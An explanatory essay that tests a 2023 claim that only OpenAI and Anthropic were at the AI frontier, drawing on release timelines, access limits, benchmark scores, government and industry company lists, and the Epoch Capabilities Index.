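# Which AI developers were at the frontier in 2023, and whether one developer's absence would have slowed progress

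## The claim made in 2023 and the terms needed to test it

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, and nearly every chatbot that came into wide use after 2022 runs on one. OpenAI, a company in San Francisco, released the best known of these chatbots, ChatGPT, to the public on 30 November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, offers a rival series of models called Claude. Google had done this kind of research for longer than either company, and its staff invented the transformer, the network design that nearly all such models use.

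In mid-2023 a critic of AI companies argued that almost no one besides OpenAI and Anthropic was offering the public systems at their level. Google might eventually, the critic said, but it had not been a serious competitor for seven months, roughly since ChatGPT appeared. The critic concluded that without Anthropic, OpenAI could have kept offering ChatGPT for longer, and later a bare GPT-4, without feeling threatened by anyone.

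*A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (Karnofsky, 2023) set out ways to avoid a catastrophe from AI. The critic was replying, in the comments, to the suggestion that one more competitor makes little difference in a field that already has many. The question matters because of Anthropic's stated reasons for existing. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that useful safety research needs very capable models, and that researchers must make every effort not to speed up the deployment of dangerous technology in the process. If the critic was right, Anthropic was pursuing this research without meeting that condition.

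### Three claims in one

The argument contains three claims, and different facts could confirm or refute each:

1. In mid-2023 almost no developer besides OpenAI and Anthropic offered outside users a system as capable as theirs (the count).
2. Google was not a serious competitor between November 2022 and mid-2023 (the judgement about Google).
3. If Anthropic had not existed, OpenAI would have released its systems later and the whole field would have moved more slowly (the counterfactual).

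The critic inferred the counterfactual from the count and the judgement about Google, but the inference also requires that OpenAI set its pace by rivals that already had comparable products on the market. OpenAI may instead have watched rivals it expected to arrive soon, especially Google, or followed its own research schedule, so the conclusion could be wrong even if the count is right. The counterfactual could also be true even if ten developers were at OpenAI's level, as long as Anthropic was the one OpenAI was responding to.

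It is easy to confuse two quantities here. The follower lag is the time between the first developer reaching a level of capability and the next one reaching it, and anyone with a good set of dates can work it out. The counterfactual delay is how much later the field would have reached that level had a particular developer never existed, and nobody can observe it. Where the missing developer was a follower, the leader would still have got there. A follower's absence can therefore delay the leader only by removing competitive pressure, meaning the effect of a rival's presence on how fast another developer trains and releases. (Even then, a later product need not mean later technology, since research can go on behind closed doors.)

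### How developers build a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes how probable each token is to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of adjustable numbers. GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, had more than 173 billion parameters by Anthropic's count. Several of the people who helped build it later founded Anthropic.

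During pretraining, the developer runs the model over a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters whenever it predicts the next token badly. This takes weeks or months. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining now uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting base model can reproduce a lot of knowledge but converses poorly, because it only continues the text it receives. It may respond to a question with a list of further questions.

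Later tuning turns the base model into a chatbot. According to its launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI took conversations between its trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the model's messages at random, sampled several alternatives to it and had the trainers rank them. It used the rankings to build a second model, the reward model, which estimates how highly people would rate an answer. OpenAI then adjusted the chatbot's parameters to favour answers with high estimates, and repeated the procedure several times. This technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes a lot of human labour but less computing power than pretraining. A developer can therefore have an excellent base model but no chatbot good enough to release.

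Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, is useful evidence because performance depends on it in a fairly regular way. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) the company described fitting a curve to the results of small models:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the model's prediction error at the end of training, C is the training compute, and c is an error that no amount of compute removes. The exponent b is negative, so the error falls as compute grows. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final error soon after the training run had started, using models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A developer with enough chips can therefore know roughly in advance what error its model will reach. But OpenAI trained the small models with the same methods as GPT-4, and a competitor with the same chips and worse methods would have had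 a higher error for the same compute.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, the most quoted benchmark of 2023, consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, so guessing earns about 25%. Anyone with access to a model can run such a test and compare the result with other people's, but the model's training data may contain the questions. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench, another well-known benchmark, had accidentally ended up in GPT-4's training data, and left that benchmark out of its results. Even when the questions aren't in the training data, test scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice, a problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap".

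Exam-style tests also mostly measure pretraining. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about as well on multiple-choice exam questions before tuning as after it. A high score is therefore good evidence that a developer has a strong model, but not that people would like to use it.

### Two levels of capability

The frontier is the highest general capability that any model had reached at a given date. Two fixed thresholds are also useful for describing the events of 2023. A system is at ChatGPT level if it is at least as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch. It is at GPT-4 level if it is at least as capable as the first version of GPT-4.

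The gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is large. OpenAI measured 70.0% for GPT-3.5 on MMLU and 86.4% for GPT-4. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth of test takers and GPT-4 in the top tenth. OpenAI also collected 5,214 prompts from users and showed people an answer from each model without telling them which was which. They preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2% of the prompts but not on the rest, so someone with everyday requests could easily have underrated the gap.

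"At least as capable" is an inexact standard, because one model can be better than another at some tasks and worse at others. OpenAI compared its own scores with the best published results from elsewhere, several of which came from PaLM, a Google research model, and its variants. One variant, U-PaLM, scored 70.7% on MMLU, slightly above GPT-3.5. PaLM also beat GPT-3.5 on a reading-comprehension test, by 70.8 points to 64.1, under a slightly different procedure. But on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks, PaLM scored 26.2%, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5. Whether Google had a model at ChatGPT's level before GPT-4 came out therefore depends a good deal on how much weight is given to coding.

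Any developer at GPT-4 level is also at ChatGPT level, so the number at ChatGPT level must be at least as large. There are two reasons to expect it to be several times larger. First, developers had more time to match ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 had finished training in early 2022, so by mid-2023 rivals had had well over a year to match it, while GPT-4 had been public for about three months. A developer that began planning a comparable model only after seeing GPT-4 would probably still have been working on it. Second, GPT-4 was so much harder to match that many developers could have passed ChatGPT level without coming close to GPT-4.

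The critic referred only to the level of OpenAI and Anthropic, without specifying a threshold for the frontier. If the threshold is GPT-4's level, Anthropic belongs on the list of frontier developers only if Claude had reached it by mid-2023, which needs to be checked. ChatGPT's level would be an easier threshold for Claude to meet, but also for every other developer's models. Switching between the two thresholds can keep the list short and Anthropic on it, even when neither threshold alone would give that result.

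### From the means to train to a product in wide use

"Developer" here means an organisation that trains its own large language models. This excludes firms that build products such as customer-service bots on another company's model, and firms that only host open-weight models, whose trained parameters others can download and run. Counting these firms would make the field look far more crowded than it was.

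A developer may have any of four things:

- the means to train a model at a given level, which is to say chips, data, skilled staff and money
- a trained model that it keeps inside the company
- a released model
- a model that large numbers of people use

A developer can have one of these without having the next. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT appeared, and by its own account chose to use it for safety research and not to offer it to the public. A count of public products that autumn would therefore have left Anthropic out. It began deploying Claude once the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed.

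That explanation puzzled at least one commenter in a forum thread on the post, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*. The commenter recalled hearing from an employee that Anthropic wanted to stay near the front without leading, but the company seemed to have released Claude while it was still ahead of any public model. The commenter guessed that other companies had equally good models in private. OpenAI did have a strong private model. It had been working on GPT-4 and the plan for its launch since early August 2022, about seven months before the public saw it. The most capable models were therefore probably already private when ChatGPT launched.

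A system counts as deployed if outside users can reach it through a website, an app or a paid programming interface. A demonstration or a research paper is not enough. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a broader definition that includes a company's internal use, but the critic was plainly talking about what the public could get.)

The critic counts released models, which is appropriate for the count but too narrow for judging who would have put pressure on OpenAI in Anthropic's place. The possible replacements also include developers with a finished but unreleased model, which they could have released fairly quickly if the market had an opening, and developers with only the chips and staff, which would have needed months of training first. These developers matter more to the answer if few others had released a model.

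### Which evidence bears on which claim

There are six kinds of evidence on these questions. In the blind votes in the table below, users choose between two answers without knowing which model wrote each one.

| Evidence | Bears on | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Release records | The count; Google | How good a system was; what developers held back |
| Test scores | The count; Google | Usefulness in practice; whether a model had met the questions in training |
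| Blind user votes | The count; Google | The quality of unreleased models; errors that voters cannot spot |
| Training compute | Google; who could have replaced Anthropic | Skill in using the chips; willingness to release |
| Insiders' accounts | Google; the counterfactual | Motives that the speaker did not know or chose not to mention |
| Arguments and models about a missing developer | The counterfactual | What would in fact have happened, since the assumptions largely fix the answer |

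Secrecy makes several of these measures less reliable. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. Any compute figure for the most important model of the period is therefore an outsider's estimate. Companies disclose even less about models they use only internally, so a count of trained but unreleased models is a minimum.

The counterfactual has the least support, though OpenAI made an early attempt to answer a related question. Before launching GPT-4, it recruited forecasters with strong track records and asked them how changes in the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the release would affect "acceleration risk", the danger that developers would race one another, let safety standards slip and bring advanced AI about sooner. The forecasters predicted that delaying GPT-4 by another six months would reduce that risk. OpenAI didn't report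 the size of the effect and described its approach as experimental. The forecasters were also considering a delay by the leader, whereas the critic's argument depends on whether the leader would have slowed down if a follower had been absent.

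## Which systems were released, by whom and when

Of the critic's three claims, the count is the easiest to check, because companies announce their releases and journalists date them. The harder part is deciding what counts as a release. Reuters' *Microsoft-backed OpenAI starts release of powerful AI known as GPT-4* (2023) described OpenAI as only beginning to release the model, and that was accurate. On the first day, according to Popular Science's *The next version of ChatGPT is live*, people could get GPT-4 by paying for a ChatGPT Plus subscription or by joining a waiting list for the API. (An API, or application programming interface, lets other companies' software send text to a model and get text back, usually for a price per token.)

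Even people with access to GPT-4 faced limits. In its launch post, *GPT-4*, OpenAI told subscribers to expect a cap on their use because it would be short of computing capacity. Developers admitted from the waiting list paid 3 cents per 1,000 tokens sent and 6 cents per 1,000 received, so a 1,000-token question with a 500-token answer cost 6 cents. By default, they could make 200 requests a minute. Only one outside partner had the version that could interpret images. ChatGPT had been free on an open website from the start, so far fewer people had access to GPT-4 in March 2023 than to ChatGPT.

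The table covers the main general-purpose systems up to March 2024. Exact dates come from developers' announcements or press reports. Dates with only a month follow the commonly reported chronology and are less certain.

| Date | Developer or seller | System | Access at that date | Own model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Nov 2022 | OpenAI | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Free, open website | Yes |
| Feb 2023 | Microsoft | Bing Chat (early GPT-4) | Waiting list | No, OpenAI's |
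| Feb 2023 | Meta | LLaMA | Weights, for approved researchers | Yes |
| 1 Mar 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Paid API | Yes |
| Mar 2023 | AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | Paid API | Yes |
| 14 Mar 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | Subscribers; waiting list for the API | Yes |
| 14 Mar 2023 | Anthropic | Claude, Claude Instant | Chat and API, on request | Yes |
| Mar 2023 | Zhipu | ChatGLM | Invitation; weights of a small version | Yes |
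| Mar 2023 | Baidu | Ernie Bot | Invitation | Yes |
| 21 Mar 2023 | Google | Bard (LaMDA) | Waiting list, US and UK | Yes |
| Apr 2023 | Alibaba | Tongyi Qianwen | Invitation | Yes |
| May 2023 | Inflection | Pi | Free website and app | Yes |
| 10 May 2023 | Google | Bard (PaLM 2) | Open website, over 180 countries and territories | Yes |
| 11 Jul 2023 | Anthropic | Claude 2 | Open website, US and UK; API for businesses | Yes |
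| Jul 2023 | Meta | Llama 2 | Open weights | Yes |
| Aug 2023 | Baidu; Zhipu | Ernie Bot; ChatGLM | Open to the public in China | Yes |
| Sep 2023 | Alibaba | Tongyi Qianwen | Open to the public in China | Yes |
| Sep 2023 | Meta | Meta AI | Test version in its messaging apps, US | Yes |
| Sep 2023 | Mistral | Mistral 7B | Open weights | Yes |
| Nov 2023 | xAI | Grok | Small test group; paying users of X in the US from December | Yes |
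| Nov 2023 | 01.AI | Yi-34B | Open weights | Yes |
| Nov 2023 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek LLM | Open weights and a website | Yes |
| 6 Dec 2023 | Google | Bard (Gemini Pro) | Open website, English, over 170 countries and territories | Yes |
| 8 Feb 2024 | Google | Gemini Advanced (Ultra 1.0) | $19.99 a month, over 150 countries and territories | Yes |
| Feb 2024 | Mistral | Mistral Large, Le Chat | Paid API; open website | Yes |
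| 4 Mar 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet | Website and API, 159 countries | Yes |
| Mar 2024 | Cohere | Command R | Paid API; weights for research | Yes |

Cohere, a Toronto company, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli one, were already selling access to their own text models before ChatGPT was released. Accounts of 2023 often leave them out, probably because their customers were mostly businesses and neither had a chatbot with a mass audience.

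### Waiting lists and borders

Anthropic released Claude in stages. It ran a closed test in late 2022, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches Claude, a Chatbot To Rival OpenAI's ChatGPT*, and then tried the model with a handful of companies, including the note-taking service Notion and the search engine DuckDuckGo. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023), dated 14 March, announced wider access, but organisations still had to request it. The public could already use Claude through Poe, an app owned by the question-and-answer site Quora. Anthropic had no open website for Claude until 11 July, when its *Claude 2* (2023) announced claude.ai for anyone in the United States or Britain. By then thousands of businesses were using Claude's API.

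Google widened access faster, at least once it had started. On 21 March, *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023) announced that people in the US and Britain could sign up for Bard. This first version ran on a "lightweight" form of LaMDA, an older Google model, and Google capped the length of each conversation. Seven weeks later, *What's ahead for Bard* (Hsiao, 2023) announced that Google was removing the waiting list and opening Bard to more than 180 countries and territories. Hsiao reported that Bard now ran on PaLM 2, which she called far more capable.

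On 30 June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's launch, anyone in most of the world could use Bard without waiting. Anthropic opened its own chatbot website eleven days later. If being at the frontier meant offering a chatbot to the public, Google had a better claim than Anthropic. The critic can therefore justify leaving Google out only on the basis of Bard's quality.

Google was slower than OpenAI to open its models to outside developers, though by less than one might expect. In March 2023, it offered its language models to selected developers in a private preview, according to Google's *PaLM API & MakerSuite* (2023). A later post, Google's *PaLM API & MakerSuite moving into public preview*, announced that PaLM 2 was open to developers generally. OpenAI already sold other GPT-3.5 models, but ChatGPT was available only on its website until 1 March 2023, as The Decoder's *OpenAI just opened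 ChatGPT-API* (2023) reported. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* says the company had cut the cost of running ChatGPT by 90% since December and passed the saving on to API customers.

Google announced Gemini, its next family of models, on 6 December 2023 in three sizes: Ultra, Pro and Nano. Pro went into Bard the same day, and Axios' *Google shows off Gemini, its latest bid to keep pace with OpenAI* (2023) gave 13 December as the date for developers and business customers. Hsiao (2023), in *Bard gets its biggest upgrade yet with Gemini*, said that Ultra, the most capable, would follow early the next year, after safety checks and a trial with selected testers. The public got Ultra on 8 February 2024, two months after its announcement, when Hsiao (2024), in *Bard becomes Gemini*, introduced a subscription that included it.

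Access also depended on where a person lived. Bard did not reach the European Union until 13 July 2023, a delay that Bloomberg Law's *Google's AI Chatbot Bard Gets Belated European Release* (2023) attributed to uncertainty about data-protection law. *Bard's latest update* (Krawczyk and Subramanya, 2023) announced Bard's launch in Brazil on the same day, along with support for more than 40 languages. Later that year Anthropic opened claude.ai to 95 countries, but VentureBeat's *Anthropic brings Claude AI to more countries, but still no Canada* noted that Canadians could use ChatGPT but not Claude's website or Bard. Anthropic announced Claude's European release on 14 May 2024 in *Claude is now available in Europe* (2024). At Christmas 2023, a person in Paris could use ChatGPT and the older version of Bard, but not claude.ai or the Gemini version of Bard.

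By March 2024 access was much broader. The Claude API was generally available in 159 countries, according to AIwire's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3 Model Family* (2024). Free users got Sonnet, the middle model of the new family, while Data Phoenix's *Anthropic announces the new Claude 3 family of models* reported that Opus, the strongest, was for paying users of the website. Google and OpenAI also divided their models this way, so free users in early 2024 formed their impression of each company from its second-best model.

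### Why Microsoft does not add a developer

Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023. It ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, according to Wikipedia's *GPT-4*, so it is weak evidence for counting Microsoft as a fourth frontier developer. Microsoft revealed this only when OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March, by which time some people outside OpenAI had been using the model for weeks.

Bing Chat's use of GPT-4 is a reason to date the model's first public use earlier, but not to count Microsoft as another frontier developer, because OpenAI had trained the model. Bing Chat and ChatGPT Plus both offered GPT-4. Without OpenAI, Microsoft would have had no GPT-4 to put into Bing, and Bing Chat's success isn't evidence that Microsoft could have trained an equivalent.

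Microsoft seems to have had some of the means to develop a leading chatbot itself. Its Azure cloud division designed the supercomputer for GPT-4 together with OpenAI, and in 2021 Microsoft and the chip company Nvidia had trained a language model with 530 billion parameters. Microsoft might therefore have replaced a missing developer, although it did not have a leading chatbot of its own in 2023.

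Quora, Notion and DuckDuckGo, which built products on Claude, stay out of the count for the same reason, though they widened Claude's reach.

Google invested $300 million in Anthropic in February 2023, according to Silicon UK (2023). The two companies still count as separate developers here because each trained its own models.

### Why releasing weights differs from running a service

Meta, Mistral and 01.AI are in the table mainly because they published their models' weights, or trained parameters. Other people can then tune the model further or sell access to it, if the licence allows. The developer pays to train the model but doesn't have to pay for other people's use of it.

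A developer that runs its model as a service pays for computing with every question. It also needs enough chips for the busiest hour, which is why OpenAI capped use of GPT-4 and kept a waiting list. But it can change the model at any time, refuse certain requests, watch for abuse and collect feedback from users. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of that control and cannot recall the copies. Meta meant to share LLaMA only with approved researchers in February 2023, but copies were circulating freely within about a week.

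It is hard to say whether a developer that releases only a model's weights has "offered the public" a system. A person who wanted to chat with Llama 2 in July 2023 needed either a capable computer and some skill, or a website run by somebody else. Meta had released the model but did not deploy a service of its own until September, when it began testing the Meta AI assistant in its apps.

The distinction between developing a model and hosting one may matter less for competition. A business could buy access to OpenAI's models through its API or to Llama 2 through a hosting company, which had no training costs to recover. Dozens of firms could offer Llama 2, so its release gave businesses more suppliers to choose from while adding only one developer, Meta.

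After 01.AI released Yi-34B, outside engineers noticed that its architecture was essentially Llama's published design. 01.AI still counts as a developer here because it trained its own parameters from scratch, which is the expensive part of building a model.

### The Chinese developers

Five of the developers in the table are Chinese, and English-language accounts of the frontier in 2023 often leave all of them out. Most people in America or Europe never used Ernie Bot, which is a fair reason to exclude it from a list of products available there, but it isn't evidence of whether Baidu could train a good model.

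Chinese regulation also makes the dates hard to compare. From August 2023, new rules required companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. Baidu and Zhipu had tested their chatbots by invitation since March, and opened them to everyone at the end of August, soon after the rules took effect. The law was therefore part of the reason their chatbots were still invitation-only in June, when a company in California could have released an equally finished product to the public.

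OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so Baidu and OpenAI were hardly competing for the same users. Baidu could have had a very capable model and still put little commercial pressure on OpenAI. Open-weight models could reach foreign developers more easily, and DeepSeek, 01.AI and Alibaba all released models in 2023 that Western developers could download.

It seems best to include the Chinese developers in the count but mark them as Chinese. They are as relevant as any other developers to the question of who could build such a system, but mostly irrelevant to the narrower question of whose product an American customer might have chosen over ChatGPT.

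### How officials and the industry drew the circle

Governments had to make a similar selection in 2023, since they could not invite everyone who had trained a language model. Silicon UK noted that Anthropic was one of four companies at a White House meeting on responsible AI in May. That meeting and the lists that followed had these members, as commonly reported:

| List | Companies | Criterion |
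|---|---|---|
| White House meeting, May 2023 | Alphabet (Google), Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | American companies "at the forefront" of AI |
| Voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | "Leading" AI companies, with no test for membership |
| Frontier Model Forum, founded July 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Develops and deploys frontier models; shows commitment to safety |
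| Voluntary commitments, September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | As in July |
| UK request for safety policies, autumn 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | "Leading frontier AI companies", with no numerical threshold |

Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft appear on every list except September's, which only added companies to July's. Microsoft's leading chatbot ran on OpenAI's model, and excluding Microsoft leaves three developers. The officials and the companies therefore agreed with the critic that very few developers were at the frontier, but they counted Google among them.

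How much this agreement is worth as evidence depends on how the companies on the lists were chosen. When asked why Meta had not been invited in May, a White House official said the meeting was for companies then leading the field, especially in consumer products. Microsoft met that standard regardless of who had trained its model. The White House would also have had little reason to seek voluntary promises from Baidu, and it would probably have invited Google because of its size even if Bard had been poor.

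Several of the July commitments applied only to models more powerful than any already released. The text listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and an image generator as examples of the existing frontier. Titan was Amazon's language model, which Amazon had so far shown only to selected customers. Its inclusion alongside GPT-4 suggests that the drafters were naming each signatory's best model rather than ranking models by any test.

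The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety research, had the most explicit criterion. It defined frontier models as those exceeding the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Under a literal reading, only a developer that had just overtaken all the others would qualify. The forum's four founders evidently meant something looser, and they judged for themselves that they met it. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

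The eight September signatories are poor evidence of a larger frontier. Nvidia mainly sold chips, Scale AI prepared training data and Palantir sold analysis software. Only Cohere appears in the release table. The British list is closer to a list of developers, but it has the same seven names as the July commitments, so it adds little independent evidence.

### How many candidates there were

A candidate here is any developer in the release table with its own general-purpose model that outsiders could use, regardless of how well it worked. Weights released under research-only licences do not count, so Meta is not a candidate until Llama 2. The figures are for the last day of each month.

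| Date | Open service or paid API | Invitation or request | Open weights only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 3: OpenAI, Cohere, AI21 | 1: Anthropic | 0 | 4 |
| June 2023 | 5: the same three, Google, Inflection | 4: Anthropic, Baidu, Alibaba, Zhipu | 0 | 9 |
| December 2023 | 12: the nine above, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek | 0 | 2: Mistral, 01.AI | 14 |
| March 2024 | 13: the twelve above, Mistral | 0 | 1: 01.AI | 14 |

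Some of these placements are debatable. Mistral had begun testing a paid API by December 2023, and Claude was open to anyone with Poe in June, though Anthropic's own service was not. Inflection was still running Pi at the end of March 2024, but Microsoft had just hired its chief executive and most of its staff, so it was no longer much of a competitor.

The totals are also minimums, because they leave out some systems. Character.AI had a popular website running on its own models before ChatGPT came out, although people used it mainly to talk to invented characters. Counting Amazon's Titan, the Falcon models from Abu Dhabi and several more Chinese chatbots, including those of ByteDance and Tencent, would raise the later totals.

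The June row matters most for the critic's claim. OpenAI and Anthropic were two of at least nine developers with a system that some outsiders could use, and six of the nine were neither Chinese nor dependent on another company's model. The critic's "almost no one" can be right only if nearly all of the other seven were clearly worse.

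## How the released systems scored on tests

Test scores help show whether the systems that the other seven developers had in use in June 2023 were clearly worse than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) has the most useful scores from that month. LMSYS, a research group that began at the University of California, Berkeley, gave results for 31 models, most of them on both MMLU and its own test, MT-bench. MT-bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, on subjects from coding to role-play. GPT-4 grades the answers out of 10.

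| Model | Developer | MMLU (%) | MT-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 86.4 | 8.99 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI | 70.0 | 7.94 |
| Claude-v1 | Anthropic | 75.6 | 7.90 |
| Claude-instant-v1 | Anthropic | 61.3 | 7.85 |
| Vicuna-33B | Meta's LLaMA, tuned by others | 59.2 | 7.12 |
| PaLM-Chat-Bison | Google | No score | 6.40 |
| Vicuna-13B | Meta's LLaMA, tuned by others | 52.1 | 6.39 |
| ChatGLM-6B | Zhipu | 36.1 | 4.50 |
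| LLaMA-13B | Meta | 47.0 | 2.61 |

GPT-4 was far ahead on both tests. Claude-v1's MMLU score was about a third of the way from GPT-3.5's to GPT-4's, and its MT-bench score was no higher than GPT-3.5's. By these scores, Anthropic had not reached GPT-4's level in June 2023, and OpenAI was the only developer that had.

The number of developers with a model at ChatGPT's level depends on the test. Two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had a model that matched or beat GPT-3.5's score on MMLU. On MT-bench only OpenAI did, because Claude-v1 scored 0.04 lower than GPT-3.5, a total of about six points across 160 graded answers. Claude-v1 did slightly better than GPT-3.5 on the opening questions (8.15 against 8.08) and worse on the follow-ups (7.65 against 7.81). The overall gap is too small to justify leaving Anthropic off the list.

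GPT-4 graded the answers on MT-bench, and LMSYS warned that a model acting as judge may favour long answers and its own answers, and may grade mathematics badly. LMSYS also found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges over 80% of the time, about as often as two humans agreed with each other. Some of GPT-4's lead on MT-bench may come from bias in its own grading, but it was also well ahead on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge.

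PaLM-Chat-Bison, the version of Google's PaLM 2 in the table, scored much lower than Claude or GPT-3.5. It also scored below Vicuna-33B, which LMSYS had made by tuning a LLaMA model on conversations that users had shared. The low score may reflect the tuning more than the underlying model. Tuning LLaMA-13B into Vicuna-13B raised its MT-bench score from 2.61 to 6.39, but its MMLU score only from 47.0 to 52.1. A developer with a strong base model could easily do badly on MT-bench if it tuned the model poorly.

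The table also omits five of the nine developers with a system in use that June (Cohere, AI21, Inflection, Baidu and Alibaba), and its only model from Zhipu is a small one. It is still good evidence that GPT-4 was ahead of Claude.

### Mathematics and coding

More of the later models have scores on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI progress, lists 92% for the first GPT-4. The best results it lists for open-weight models of 2023 are 74% for Mistral's Mixtral, released that December, and 70% for Meta's Llama 2 70B. Alibaba's Qwen-14B got 61%. Mixtral came out nine months after GPT-4 and still got more than three times as many problems wrong.

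The evidence on coding is thinner. When LMSYS broke MT-bench scores down by subject, GPT-4 stood out from GPT-3.5 and Claude in coding and reasoning. Google's older PaLM models also compared much worse with GPT-3.5 on coding than on knowledge, so a count of frontier developers based on coding alone would probably have been lower, at least in early 2023.

### Why a developer's own scores can mislead

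Most of the scores that circulated in 2023 came from the developers themselves. LMSYS took the MMLU figures for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in the table above from two outside collections, but those figures match the ones OpenAI had published.

One problem is that MMLU's questions had been online since 2020, so they may have ended up in training data, as parts of BIG-bench did. Outsiders cannot check for this without the training data.

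Newer questions avoid this, since no model released in March 2023 can have been trained on an exam written in 2024, but they are often too hard to be informative. On mock papers from 2024 and 2025 for the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, Epoch AI lists 1% for GPT-4 and 3% for Claude 2. These scores are weak evidence that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI in July 2023, because both models failed almost every question and a couple of lucky answers could produce the difference.

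Developers also choose which results to publish. Epoch AI acknowledges that the scores they report may be cherry-picked, and tries to offset this by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad scores.

Scores also depend on how the tester asks the question and reads the answer. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities*, an independent test of Google's Gemini from December 2023, used all 14,042 of MMLU's multiple-choice questions in two ways. In one version, the prompt contained five worked examples, and the tester took the first character of the model's reply as its answer. In the other, the prompt also told the model to think step by step, and a program searched the reply for an answer. If the program found none, it entered "C", so a model that refused to answer or used an unexpected format could still be marked correct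 about a quarter of the time.

The testers decided against asking each question many times and combining the answers, because that costs far more and would often be impractical. Google had used this method in its own comparison with GPT-4.

### Gemini Ultra against GPT-4

Google's report on the new models, *Gemini* (2023), compares Gemini Ultra with GPT-4 on MMLU under three procedures:

- **Direct answer.** The model gives the single answer it computes to be most probable.
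- **Plain vote.** The model works through the question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time. Because it picks its words partly at random, the attempts differ, and the most common final answer wins.
- **Routed vote.** The model again makes 32 reasoned attempts, but the majority answer counts only if enough of them agree. Otherwise the direct answer stands.

Google required a minimum level of agreement among a model's attempts for the routed vote, reasoning that a vote over contradictory attempts may be worse than the direct answer. It set this level separately for each model, using questions reserved for the purpose.

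| Procedure | Gemini Ultra (%) | GPT-4 (%) | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 84.0 | 84.2 | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
| Plain vote | 85.0 | 87.3 | GPT-4 by 2.3 |
| Routed vote | 90.0 | 87.3 | Gemini Ultra by 2.7 |

GPT-4's lead over Gemini Ultra grows when the models use only reasoning and a plain vote. Gemini Ultra moves ahead only when Google adds the rule for falling back on the direct answer. That rule raised Gemini Ultra's score by five points and did not change GPT-4's.

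The routed vote is a legitimate procedure. Google applied it to both models and also published results for the other two procedures. But someone who typed a question into Google's chatbot would normally have got one reply, with no vote over 32 attempts, so the direct-answer scores better reflect what the public was offered. On those scores the two models were effectively level, with a gap of 0.2 points, or about 28 questions out of 14,042.

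GPT-4's own score also varies. It is 84.2% or 87.3% here, depending on the procedure, and 86.4% in OpenAI's report. A rival developer could place GPT-4 above or below its own model by choosing which of these scores to quote.

Google had roughly matched GPT-4 on MMLU by the time it released Gemini Ultra in February 2024, eleven months after GPT-4's release. A single exam cannot show whether it had matched GPT-4 more generally.

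### How the ECI combines many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to overcome the weaknesses of single tests. Different models have taken different tests, and if one model scores 70% on an easy exam and another scores 40% on a hard one, the raw scores don't show which is better.

Some models, however, have taken both exams, and their results show how much harder one is than the other. The ECI uses this overlap. As Epoch AI explains, it assumes that the score of model m on benchmark b follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1:

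score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is the benchmark's slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability, and it is higher when the benchmark's questions are all about equally hard than when they range from easy to hard.

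Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 120 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 126 should score about 77% on it, and a model with a capability of 113 about 20%, so the benchmark separates them well. Models at 145 and 150 should both score over 99%, so it is useless for telling them apart.

The calculation goes roughly like this:

1. Collect benchmark scores and express each as a number between 0 and 1. A model normally needs at least four.
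2. Estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, looking for the values that make the predicted scores fit the real ones best.
3. Stretch and shift the resulting scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model of June 2024, gets 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, gets 150.

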